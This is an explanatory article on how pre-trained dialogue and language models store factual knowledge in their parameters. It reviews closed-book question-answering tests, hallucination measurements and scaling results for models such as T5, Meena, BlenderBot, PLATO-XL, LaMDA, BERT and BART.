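# Factual knowledge stored in the parameters of pre-trained dialogue models, and how reliable it is

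## Dialogue models, pre-training and knowledge held in parameters

A dialogue model is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Google's Meena and LaMDA were early examples, and present-day chat assistants are their successors. Each is built on a language model, which takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Such a model can answer many factual questions (who wrote *The Origin of Species*, where a band first played) without looking anything up. The information it uses must already be stored in its parameters, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, where "knowledge" means only that the model can produce the right answer, not that it understands or believes it.

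### How a fact gets into the weights

Most parameters are weights, numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, and people use the two words almost interchangeably. The network reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, it computes a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that an answer is therefore a likely continuation of a question. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model puts high probability on "Charles", and after "Charles", on "Darwin".

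Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training, repeats this prediction task over a huge body of text. Take the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk", and treat "Boardwalk" as one token. The model receives everything up to "the" and outputs its probabilities for the next token. The training program then computes a penalty called the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 3.9 if $p$ is 0.02, and 0.7 if $p$ is 0.5. Gradient descent then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves every weight slightly in that direction.

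A model with only English grammar can predict a noun at this point in the sentence. One that also associates gigs with places can predict a venue, and one that links Oasis with Manchester can narrow the options to Manchester venues. For the loss on this sentence to become small, the model has to put most of the probability on "Boardwalk". Its weights must therefore tie that name to Oasis's first gig in particular, because nothing earlier in the sentence reveals it. Training stores such facts because they lower the loss further than grammar and general associations can, not because an engineer instructs it to.

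A model is trained to predict everything in the text, whether or not it is true. In the textbook's examples, a sentence about the author of *A Room of One's Own* can teach a model that Virginia Woolf wrote it, and many sentences like "The professor said that he" can teach it that professors are men. The loss has no term for truth, so learning a widely copied error reduces it just as learning a fact does.

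Language models rarely learn a fact from seeing it once. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took intermediate snapshots of OLMo, an open language model, and resumed its pre-training. They inserted passages about invented things, such as a "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars, that the model could not have seen before. In one version, the model saw each passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. After each exposure, the probability the model gave to the correct ending jumped, then fell as training moved on to other text. The model retains a fact when these gains outpace the forgetting between exposures, which is a reason to expect trouble with long-tail facts, those that appear rarely in the training text.

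The network is nearly always a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as the standard architecture for large language models. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between positions, so the list at "the" can gain information that the sentence concerns Oasis and a first gig. Feed-forward layers process one token at a time (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*, a University of New Mexico teaching resource, estimates that the feed-forward layers in a typical mid-sized model contain about half of all parameters and the attention layers about 38 percent. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the feed-forward layers as the main carriers of factual recall.

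A model that has only been pre-trained is poor at dialogue. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable continuation, since requests sometimes come in lists. Developers fix this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. Further rounds of training then reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it can add or disturb facts, but most of what a model can recall comes from the far larger pre-training text.

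A conversation does not change a model's weights. A user who corrects a chatbot changes only the model's input text, so the correction is lost when the conversation ends unless the product saves it and adds it to the input of later conversations.

### Closed-book questions and three ways to get them wrong

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack*, borrowed the terms "closed-book" and "open-book" from school examinations. In a closed-book test, the model has no access to documents or search. In an open-book test, a retrieval system fetches documents when the question is asked and places them in the model's context. A correct answer may then come from the documents, whereas a closed-book test isolates what the parameters supply. Many current assistants can call a search engine, so their users see a mix of closed-book and open-book answers.

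A closed-book answer comes without a source, and it reads just as smoothly when it is wrong. Roberts and colleagues asked T5, a Google model trained to fill gaps in text, what the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch. T5 answered "confetti"; the expected answer was "warmth". This is a hallucination, a fluent statement presented as fact that is false or has no support. According to the textbook, hallucinations occur because training favours predictable, coherent text and, in its basic form, does nothing to enforce truth.

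A model could instead decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. To abstain at the right times, it must be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Fine-tuning on human preferences can help, but the preference data vary in quality. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a pair of responses to the question of whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, in which the preferred response falsely claims that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies".

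A wrong closed-book answer can come from any of three failures, and they call for different repairs.

A model may never have stored a given fact during training. For example, a small model may not store the name of Bobby Paterson, a bassist in the Scottish band Love and Money, if its training text mentions him only once or twice. In that case, no rewording of the question will retrieve his name, though more parameters or more training text about Scottish bands might help. A model can also store a fact and lose it before training ends. *LMEnt* (2025), a toolkit for tracing knowledge through pre-training, counts the facts a model learns and forgets between successive snapshots.

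A model can also fail to answer a question about a fact that its weights hold. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly completes the Wikipedia passage about Oasis's first gig but fails on the bare question "Where did Oasis play their first show?" The paper calls storing the fact "encoding" and producing it in answer to an ordinary question "recall", and it tests encoding by having the model complete the original passage. Adding more text about Oasis to the training data does not address a failure of recall. Thinking mode, in which the model writes intermediate text before its answer, sometimes solves it.

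The third possibility is that the model stored and recalled the fact correctly, but the fact has since changed. When Roberts and colleagues asked T5 who was Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, it answered James Brokenshire. The answer key listed Karen Bradley, who took over the post in January 2018. A trained model's weights do not change when the facts do. An external store of documents is easier to keep current because its owner can edit it without expensive retraining, as *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) notes.

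### What a right or wrong answer is evidence of

Test scores do not directly measure the knowledge stored in a model's parameters, because several factors can make them overstate or understate it.

Guessing inflates scores. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that has stored none of the answers scores about 25 percent, and one that has stored 40 percent of them and guesses the rest scores about 55 percent. Open questions are harder to guess, but a model can still do well by naming the most famous candidate.

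Inference is harder to rule out. Calderon and colleagues sketch how a model could arrive at the Boardwalk without having stored the fact about the gig: Oasis formed in Manchester, the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester music club in the 1990s, and it hosted early gigs by emerging bands. Each premise is a stored fact, but the conclusion is a good guess. The difference may hardly matter to a user when the guess is right, but it matters to someone counting stored facts. The same reasoning would also produce "the Boardwalk" for Manchester bands that started out somewhere else.

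Another problem is contamination, the presence of test questions in the training text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of MMLU, a public test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions that is on the web, where programs that collect training text can pick it up. The answer to a contaminated question still comes from the parameters, so in a narrow sense the model has the knowledge. But the score no longer estimates how the model would do on comparable unpublished questions.

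Answers marked wrong can mislead as well, because not all of them are errors. In 2020, Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 T5 answers that automatic scoring had rejected for not matching an answer key. Only 93 of them, or 62 percent, were wrong. Another 20 differed from the key only in phrasing (the key had Kate Mulgrew, and T5 gave her full name, Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew). For 20 more, the key left out acceptable answers (it listed only "Florida" for where the United States launches space shuttles, and T5 named a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center). The last 17 questions, including the one about Northern Ireland, had no definite answer without a date or other missing context. After adjusting for these problems, the researchers put the model's accuracy at 57.8 percent, compared with scores in the mid-thirties under strict matching. Newer benchmarks often use a second language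 model as the grader, which removes much of the phrasing problem, but an incomplete or outdated key can still cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

Closed-book scores still have some use despite these errors. Comparisons between models evaluated on the same test with the same scoring are more reliable than any absolute score, because many of the errors affect all the models alike.

### Model size, data size and log-linear growth

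A "bigger" language model can have more parameters (model size) or more tokens in its training text (data size). Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models have two parameter counts, total and active, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Model size limits how much a network can store, which researchers call knowledge capacity and measure in bits per parameter. The data determine which facts the model can learn and how often each one appears in training.

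Developers tend to increase parameter count and training text together. Jurafsky and Martin cite a result that supports this practice. For a computing budget $C$, the best parameter count and the best token count each grow roughly as $\sqrt{C}$, so four times the computing power calls for about twice the parameters and twice the text. When a new model answers more questions than its smaller predecessor, the comparison alone therefore cannot show which increase was responsible.

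The experiment with invented facts separates the effect of model size from that of the amount of training data. Chang and colleagues measured how much seeing a fact once raised the log probability of the right ending. The rise was clearly larger in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion, though two model sizes are weak evidence for a general claim about size. Snapshots of the same model after 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens showed no significant improvement. Their hypothesis, which seems plausible, is that more data still helps because a larger and more varied corpus repeats more different facts often enough for the model to retain them.

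Many results on stored knowledge take a log-linear form, in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time size grows by a fixed *factor*. The T5 models make a clean example. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of T5 to answer trivia questions closed-book, with these results on the test set of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions:

| Parameters | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 220 million | 29.1 |
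| 770 million | 35.9 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 |
| 11 billion | 50.1 |

Each model is between 3.5 and 4 times the size of the one before, and each step adds about 7 points. A simple formula comes within a quarter of a point of all four scores:

$$\text{score} \approx 29.1 + 12.4 \, \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{N}{220 \text{ million}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. Ten times the parameters add about 12 points, and a doubling adds a little under 4. Plotted against the logarithm of size, the scores lie on a straight line. Against size itself they flatten quickly: the first 6.8 points cost 550 million extra parameters, and the last 6.7 cost 8 billion.

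Forgetting in the OLMo experiment follows the same pattern, but as a decline. The model loses about as large a share of its gain on an invented fact between the 10th and 100th steps after the peak as it does between the 100th and 1,000th.

Extrapolating such a line is risky. The T5 formula reaches 100 percent at somewhere over 100 trillion parameters, then gives impossible scores above 100 percent. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how well models recall scholarly references, instead fits an S-shaped curve, with a combination of log model size and log topic frequency on the horizontal axis. The curve has a floor, where models fill in a template with made-up details, then a section of log-linear improvement, then a ceiling. The four T5 scores look like points in the log-linear section, and they are poor evidence of where that section begins or ends.

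## Scaling experiments on dialogue models, from Meena to LaMDA

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Google, Facebook and Baidu built a series of dialogue models with billions of parameters and reported that conversation improved. Their experiments show less clearly whether the bigger models also knew more, because most tests had people rate whether replies were sensible or enjoyable, and only a few checked whether the replies were true.

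### Meena and BlenderBot

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, introduced Google's 2.6-billion-parameter model Meena. They trained it only on public social media conversations, totalling 40 billion words (61 billion tokens), so its training data included a fact only if someone had mentioned it in conversation. Still, in one published conversation, Meena mentions *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and correctly adds that *Moonrise Kingdom* has the same director. In another, its reply includes a joke that a cow went to Harvard to study "bovine sciences". Jokes like this are part of why factual errors are hard to count in free conversation.

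Training ran through the text 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. Meena could overfit this text, meaning that its predictions kept improving on the training conversations while getting worse on others. Overfitting is a sign that a network is storing details of its training text. Adiwardana and colleagues took this as evidence of "a surprisingly large model capacity", since the dataset held more than 20 tokens for every parameter. They did not check whether the stored details included facts.

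Crowdworkers judged whether each of Meena's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena's score was the average of the percentage of replies judged to make sense and the percentage judged specific. Crowdworkers were told to mark a reply as not making sense if it was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. A false statement could therefore lower the score, but nobody counted false statements separately from the other faults.

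The researchers trained many versions of Meena, varying the number of layers, the length of training and other settings, and compared each version's conversation score with its perplexity. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Differences in perplexity accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the conversation score. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and scored 72 percent. Adding a filter and tuning the sampling better raised its score to 79 percent, compared with 86 percent for people.

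Later in 2020, Facebook released BlenderBot, which Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) described in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. They built it in sizes of 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. They pre-trained the two larger models on 1.5 billion Reddit comments and the smallest on a less filtered version of the same data, then fine-tuned all three on crowdworkers' conversations that displayed personality, empathy and knowledge. Judges read pairs of conversations and picked the speaker they would rather talk to. They preferred the 2.7-billion-parameter model to Meena 75 percent of the time, and the 9.4-billion-parameter model to Meena 67 percent of the time. When the two BlenderBot models were compared directly, the 2.7-billion-parameter model won 56 percent of the votes, even though the larger model was better at predicting text (a perplexity of 12.2 against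 13.3).

Roller and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy at each model size, but they found it "relatively easy to goad" their models into false statements. The 2.7-billion-parameter model described Wojciech Zaremba, a Polish-born AI researcher, as an Italian footballer, and Amon Tobin, a Brazilian electronic musician, as an American singer. Such errors seldom appeared in the crowdworkers' test chats, which opened with "Hi!", could end after 14 turns and rarely went beyond hobbies and pets. The models also tended to change the subject before discussing it in depth.

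A version of BlenderBot that could read Wikipedia described both men correctly, but judges liked it less than the version without Wikipedia. They preferred it to Meena in 61 percent of comparisons, compared with 75 percent for the other version. The researchers suspected that it used knowledge when the chat did not call for any. A model with better access to facts can score lower on this kind of test, so the results are weak evidence of what the parameters hold.

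### PLATO-XL and the claim that size eases hallucination

Bao, He and colleagues (2021), in *PLATO-XL*, made a much stronger claim for the benefits of size. They trained English and Chinese dialogue models at Baidu with 11 billion parameters each, again on social media conversations. They argued that the model absorbs common knowledge into its "huge parameters" and therefore hallucinates less, citing the closed-book results of Roberts and colleagues in support.

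The paper scored hallucination separately, unlike the Meena and BlenderBot papers. Each model held conversations with itself for five rounds, and crowdworkers checked the replies in 50 of these conversations for factual errors. A score of 0 means no errors and 1 means an error in every reply.

| Language | Model | Parameters | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | DialoGPT | 345 million | 0.516 |
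| English | PLATO-2 | 1.6 billion | 0.152 |
| English | BlenderBot | 2.7 billion | 0.128 |
| English | PLATO-XL | 11 billion | 0.024 |
| Chinese | CDial-GPT | 95 million | 0.388 |
| Chinese | PLATO-2 | 336 million | 0.056 |
| Chinese | ProphetNet-X | 379 million | 0.296 |
| Chinese | EVA | 2.8 billion | 0.356 |
| Chinese | PLATO-XL | 11 billion | 0.016 |

Only the English rows look like a scaling curve. In the Chinese rows, PLATO-2 has about an eighth of EVA's parameters and less than a sixth of its hallucination score. The models in the table differ in training text, design and fine-tuning as well as in size. Isolating the effect of size would require a smaller PLATO-XL trained on the same data, which Bao and colleagues did not report.

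The scoring rules also counted any reply that was both incoherent and uninformative as a hallucination, whether or not it stated a fact. In each language, the models with the highest hallucination scores also had low coherence scores, so part of the gap between models probably reflects incoherent replies rather than missing knowledge. The sample was also small, since all the scores are multiples of 0.004, which suggests 250 rated replies per model. If so, the English PLATO-XL made 6 errors and BlenderBot made 32.

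A model can also avoid factual errors by not stating facts, and PLATO-XL seems to have often done so. *PLATO-K* (2022), a follow-up study, tested it on 50 everyday topics and 50 that called for knowledge. On the everyday topics, 0.4 percent of its replies contained checkable factual information. The study's example of a typical chit-chat reply, "I like dancing", cannot usefully be called a hallucination. On the knowledge topics, 10.8 percent of replies contained checkable factual information, but only 6.8 percent contained accurate information, so more than a third of the factual replies were wrong.

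The new model, PLATO-K, had 22 billion parameters, and half of its pre-training text was converted into dialogue from sources such as news, books and encyclopedias. Even without search, 42.8 percent of its replies on the knowledge topics contained factual information and 33.6 percent contained accurate information, so nearly four in five factual replies were accurate. The researchers thought that the extra parameters and other technical changes had helped only a little. That is plausible, since PLATO-XL had been trained on little besides social media comments, but they did not test a model of PLATO-XL's size trained on the new text.

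### Stored knowledge as a substitute for documents

Zhao, Wu and Xu (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Knowledgeable to Ground Open Domain Dialogues?*, asked whether a model could hold an informed conversation without documents. They used three collections of crowdworkers' conversations about set topics. In the best known, Wizard of Wikipedia, one speaker tells the other about a topic and can consult Wikipedia passages. The researchers removed the passages and had models with 345 million parameters write the next reply from the conversation alone.

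The researchers tested DialoGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 further trained on Reddit dialogues, both with and without fine-tuning on the crowdworkers' conversations. They also tested the original GPT-2 with the same fine-tuning. For comparison, they used DRD, a leading model of the time that read the passages. Four judges, using search engines when they were unsure, assessed replies to 500 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations on topics common in the fine-tuning data and 500 on topics rare or absent there. The table gives the percentage of all replies that offered any knowledge and the percentage that offered correct knowledge.

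| Model | Common topics: any | Common topics: correct | Rare topics: any | Rare topics: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 33.2 | 21.0 | 25.6 | 13.8 |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 74.6 | 42.6 | 68.8 | 36.0 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 77.4 | 47.6 | 74.6 | 41.4 |
| DRD, with documents | 67.8 | 50.4 | 64.2 | 42.0 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled DialoGPT's rate of correct replies on rare topics. The fine-tuning conversations could have taught it few of the relevant facts, so most of that knowledge was probably already in the weights, and fine-tuning got the model to use it. This is early evidence that a model can store a fact without producing it.

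Zhao and colleagues concluded that pre-trained models are knowledgeable enough for such conversations. The fine-tuned GPT-2 gave nearly as many correct replies as DRD but made many more mistakes. On common topics, about 30% of its replies offered knowledge that judges did not mark as correct, compared with 17% for DRD. The fine-tuned models were good at general knowledge but poor at numbers, dates and places. When asked about Elvis Presley, one model gave his year of death as 1969, eight years early, and another described him moving to Nashville at 14 in 1926, before he was born. The experiment used only one model size, so it cannot show whether more parameters would have prevented the date errors.

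The conversations used for fine-tuning were also flawed. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, checked the same three collections against the passages the human speakers had in front of them. Two linguists read 200 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and found that 62 percent contained something the passage did not support. When crowdworkers repeated the check on 4,000 replies, the figure was 74.4 percent.

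Here "hallucination" means anything a reader cannot verify from the supplied passage, including true facts from elsewhere and the speaker's own opinions and experiences. Opinions and other personal remarks made up about half of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia. People naturally talk this way, so the 62 percent does not measure how often crowdworkers said false things.

Most models trained on these conversations produced unsupported content more often than the humans did. A fine-tuned GPT-2 with the passage in its input did so in 81.2 percent of replies on Wizard of Wikipedia, and DoHA, a model designed to attend to the passage separately, did so in 68.5 percent. Both also exceeded the human rate on the other two collections. The exception was CTRL, a GPT-2 variant with control signals that steer it towards the passage, at 36.0 percent on Wizard of Wikipedia. Its rate was lower largely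 because it copied from the passage, and the linguists classed 42 percent of its replies as uncooperative because they did not fit the conversation.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that both the data and the models were at fault. This result suggests a limit on what extra parameters can do. A larger model may store more facts, but if its fine-tuning conversations often contain unsupported claims, it will also learn to make them. BlenderBot's fine-tuning data included Wizard of Wikipedia.

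### How LaMDA's researchers measured factual support

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) scored factual support separately and reported it for three sizes of one model family, which the Meena, BlenderBot and PLATO-XL papers had not done. Google pre-trained LaMDA models with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters on 1.56 trillion words of text, which included dialogue from public forums, Wikipedia, other web pages and documents about programming.

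The researchers defined two measures. Suppose a model gives $N$ replies, of which $C$ make claims about the external world, and authoritative sources support the claims in $S$ of them. Then

$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad \text{informativeness} = \frac{S}{N}.$$

If 60 of 100 replies make claims and sources support 45 of those 60, groundedness is 75 percent and informativeness is 45 percent. "That's a great idea" makes no claim, so it lowers informativeness but does not affect groundedness. Statements about an invented persona, such as "I baked three cakes last week", do not count as claims either. Reporting both measures avoids the problem with PLATO-XL's score, because a model that rarely states facts will have low informativeness even if it makes few errors.

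Three crowdworkers judged each reply using a search tool, and the majority decided. The test used 784 conversation turns from Wizard of Wikipedia. Groundedness is close to accuracy but not identical, because a source can be wrong and the crowdworkers may be unable to find a source for a true claim.

### How LaMDA checked a draft

The researchers fine-tuned LaMDA in two stages. In the quality and safety stage, the model learned to predict how crowdworkers would rate a reply. It could then write several replies, discard those it predicted to be unsafe and choose the one with the best predicted quality. Sensibleness counted three times as much towards quality as specificity or interestingness. The researchers also trained the model to write replies like those in 800,000 turns of dialogue that had passed these filters.

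In the groundedness stage, LaMDA learned to use a toolset of a search system, a calculator and a translator. The toolset takes a text query and returns short pieces of text, with web addresses for those from the open web. LaMDA learned to use it by imitating crowdworkers who had looked up the claims in its replies and rewritten the replies to fit what they found.

In one published exchange, a user asks LaMDA what it thinks of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The model drafts a reply praising her work and adding that she was one of the artists who inspired Miró. This sounds reasonable, but the researchers point out that the dates do not fit. Gascoigne had no solo exhibition until the early 1970s, and they put the end of Miró's active years in the late 1960s.

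The user does not see this draft. It goes back into the model, which generates the search query "Miró and Gascoigne". The search system returns an extract from a gallery's website about Gascoigne starting her artistic career late in life. The model repeats the query and gets the next result, which says that she practised ikebana, Japanese flower arranging, before she took up sculpture. A label at the start of each output determines whether it goes to the toolset or to the user, and this one goes to the user. The final reply leaves out Miró, mentions the flower arranging and links to the gallery's page.

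The search results neither supported nor contradicted the claim about Miró, and the model replaced it with a claim they did support. It had generated the false claim from its parameters and took the replacement from a document.

The procedure did not always work. In another published conversation, LaMDA correctly told a user that Yuri Gagarin had never landed on the moon. When the user then asked what Gagarin had collected in space, LaMDA answered that he had brought back moon rocks. When LaMDA played Mount Everest for a teaching exercise, about 30 percent of its replies contained facts that crowdworkers could not trace to a known source.

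### Groundedness by size, before and after fine-tuning

The appendix to Thoppilan and colleagues gives these percentages:

| Parameters | Pre-trained only: groundedness | Pre-trained only: informativeness | Fully fine-tuned: groundedness | Fully fine-tuned: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 45.0 | 29.2 | 53.0 | 41.8 |
| 8 billion | 47.1 | 29.5 | 64.6 | 50.2 |
| 137 billion | 57.9 | 41.3 | 73.2 | 62.3 |

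Groundedness and informativeness both rise with model size in both conditions. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more capacity to memorise uncommon knowledge. The largest pre-trained model made claims in about 71 percent of its replies, compared with about 65 percent for the smallest, so its higher groundedness did not come from making claims less often. These shares are calculated by dividing informativeness by groundedness.

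The models in the table differ in the amount of training text as well as in size. The two smaller ones trained for 501,000 and 521,000 steps and the largest for 3 million, all at 256,000 tokens per step, which comes to roughly 130 billion tokens for each of the smaller models and 770 billion for the largest. The 10.8-point increase from 8 billion to 137 billion parameters therefore reflects about 17 times the parameters and nearly six times the text, and these figures do not show how much each contributed.

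The step from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters comes much closer to varying size alone. Before fine-tuning, it added 2.1 points of groundedness, a gap that chance could easily produce with around 500 claim-making replies per model. After full fine-tuning, the same step added 11.6 points, which is too large a gain to put down to chance. But those models could search, so the gain may come as much from better use of the toolset as from better stored knowledge. LaMDA's series is therefore weaker evidence than the T5 results that parameters alone add factual knowledge.

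The 137-billion-parameter model also improved without getting larger. Its groundedness rose from 57.9 to 67.9 percent in the quality and safety stage, before it could look anything up. One explanation is that the model could already generate better candidate responses and the learned ratings helped it pick them, since crowdworkers were again instructed to reject factual errors when judging sensibleness. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogue may have helped as well. Either way, the pre-trained model could have avoided many of its errors using knowledge it had already stored.

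The toolset stage then raised groundedness to 73.2 percent and informativeness from 50.5 to 62.3 percent. After this stage, about 85 percent of the largest model's replies made claims, and roughly 23 percent of all replies made a claim without adequate support. LaMDA was more informative than crowdworkers without search tools, but far less informative than crowdworkers with them. The researchers concluded that scaling alone improved factual grounding less than it improved conversation quality, and noted that Shuster and colleagues had also found limited benefits from pure scaling.

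### Why Meena and LaMDA are hard to compare

A comparison of Meena and LaMDA cannot isolate the effect of scale on factual knowledge. LaMDA has about 50 times as many parameters, and its training set has nearly 40 times as many words, but the models also differ in network design and training text. Meena was trained on social media conversations, while LaMDA's training mixture included an encyclopedia. LaMDA was also fine-tuned on human ratings and given a search system. Adiwardana and colleagues did not measure Meena's groundedness, so there is no factual score to compare with LaMDA's.

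LaMDA had more data than Meena only in the sense that its training text was more varied. The largest LaMDA was trained on several hundred billion tokens from a very large collection, whereas Meena was trained repeatedly on the same 61 billion. Counting those repeats, Meena processed about 10 trillion tokens, roughly 13 times as many as the largest LaMDA.

Thoppilan and colleagues cite the Meena experiments as evidence of a strong correlation between model size and dialogue quality. But those experiments correlated quality with perplexity, which the researchers had changed in several ways, including longer training. The distinction matters because, of BlenderBot's two larger models, the one with more parameters and lower perplexity did not perform better.

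### From dialogue models to chat assistants

Meena and PLATO-XL learned only from conversation, and BlenderBot's pre-training text was also conversation, but only half of LaMDA's training data was dialogue. LaMDA's researchers note that it could serve as a general language model before fine-tuning, and their published examples show the fine-tuned version writing Python code and telling a story in French, German and English. PLATO-K's designers broadened their data similarly by turning books and news into dialogue.

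Teaching a pre-trained model to converse took so little extra data that developers had little reason to pre-train a separate model for chat. LaMDA's human-annotated examples amounted to less than 0.001 percent of its pre-training data. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was a general language model fine-tuned for conversation. Google launched its Bard chatbot on a version of LaMDA in March 2023 and moved it to PaLM 2, a general-purpose model, two months later.

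## Closed-book tests of models of different sizes

Closed-book questions are a more direct test of which facts a model has stored than ratings of its conversations, which give little information about this. The questions work on any language model, even one that cannot hold a conversation, and have become the standard measure of parametric knowledge.

### From filling in blanks to answering questions

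Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) ran an early version of the test in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, using incomplete sentences such as "Dante was born in ___" instead of questions. They counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. BERT, a Google model, performed best. Its pre-training consisted largely of filling in hidden words, so it could take the test without fine-tuning. The largest set of facts, from the public database Wikidata, contained 34,039 facts in 41 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's manufacturer.

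BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 32.3 percent on this set, and BERT-base, with 110 million, scored 31.1 percent. Both were trained on the same text, so tripling the parameters added only 1.2 points. But a rule that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answers for the relation could score 22.0 percent, so a good part of both scores may come from guessing.

That rule fails when each answer belongs to a single subject, as a capital belongs to one country. On the 937 facts of this type, the rule scored 1.8 percent, BERT-base 68.0 percent and BERT-large 74.5 percent. These scores are much better evidence of stored facts, and the gap between the two sizes is wider. By contrast, BERT-large got only 1.4 percent of birth dates right, slightly less than the rule's 1.9 percent.

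Petroni and colleagues argued that their scores were a lower bound on the factual knowledge stored in the models, because they had written only one sentence per relation and another wording might have worked better. Some of the answers marked wrong support this. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT-large ranked "dogs" first and the expected answer, "dog", third. But their argument leaves out lucky guesses, which raise the scores. The test allowed only single-token answers, which ruled out most full names.

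Roberts and colleagues removed that restriction in 2020 by fine-tuning T5 to write out answers to ordinary questions. Besides TriviaQA, they used Natural Questions and WebQuestions, two collections of questions that people had typed into search engines.

| T5 model | Natural Questions (%) | WebQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 |
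| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 |
| 11 billion, with extra training on names and dates | 34.8 | 40.8 |

The largest model, with fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, scored 6.7 points higher on Natural Questions, 9.3 higher on WebQuestions and 21.0 higher on TriviaQA. All three tests used the same models, so the gain from extra parameters depends heavily on the questions.

For the extra training, the researchers blanked out names and dates in Wikipedia sentences and trained T5 to restore them for 100,000 steps before fine-tuning. This raised the 11-billion-parameter model's TriviaQA score from 50.1 to 60.5 percent. By the log-linear formula for T5, a model would need about seven times as many parameters to gain as much from size alone. The experiment does not show whether the extra training taught T5 new facts or gave it practice in producing facts it had already stored. Since two models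 of the same size can differ by 10 points, it is hard to infer a model's size from its score.

T5's pre-training included some labelled reading-comprehension examples, which might have given it an advantage, so the researchers repeated the tests with a version pre-trained only on unlabelled text. Its scores were similar. With the extra training on names and dates, the largest model pre-trained this way scored 42.8 percent on WebQuestions, just above the 42.4 percent of the best document-search system in the comparison. It trailed that system on the other two tests, but closed-book answering had begun to look like a practical alternative to search.

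### Questions that the models had already practised

These scores also depended on how the test sets were built. Each set comes with training questions for fine-tuning. Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that about 30 percent of the test questions nearly duplicated a training question. A model can answer these by remembering its fine-tuning examples, even if it stored nothing relevant during pre-training.

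Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, examined how much overlap between training and test questions had inflated the results. They fine-tuned BART, a Facebook model similar in design to T5, and it scored 30.0 percent on WebQuestions, 24.9 percent on TriviaQA and 23.0 percent on Natural Questions. They then made a closed-book test from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, by leaving out the passages. Only about 1 percent of the SQuAD test questions resembled a training question, and BART scored 1.5 percent.

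On WebQuestions, BART gave 609 correct answers, and 604 of them matched an answer in the fine-tuning data. The other five recombined words from those answers and from the question. BART was right on about half of the questions whose answers appeared in the fine-tuning data and on fewer than 1 percent of the rest. It had also learned to favour answers from that data. Of all the answers it gave, right or wrong, 88.5 percent appeared there, although only 59.3 percent of the test questions had a correct answer that did.

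This is a serious objection to the absolute scores, but the drop to 1.5 percent probably exaggerates the problem. Many SQuAD questions make little sense without their passage. Petroni and colleagues had earlier selected 305 that make sense alone and have one-token answers, and BERT-large answered 17.4 percent of them correctly without fine-tuning. A model also hasn't necessarily copied an answer that appears in the fine-tuning data, since "Florence" can answer many different questions.

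The objection also applies less to the trend with size than to the scores themselves. Overlap could inflate the scores of all four T5 models without causing the rise from 29 to 50 percent on TriviaQA. It would contribute to the rise only if larger models benefited more from it, which is possible, but Wang and colleagues tested only one size of BART, so we can't tell from their results.

They also trained BART on the SQuAD passages and then had it restore answers that they had blanked out. It restored 87.3 percent of the answers when trained on 20 passages, 66.3 percent with 547, 34.3 percent with 1,094, and only 3.9 percent with 6,020. A few thousand paragraphs are very little text for a network with several hundred million parameters, so the training procedure is a more likely cause of the drop than a lack of capacity. Even when BART could fill in most of the blanks, it failed on most questions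 about the same passages.

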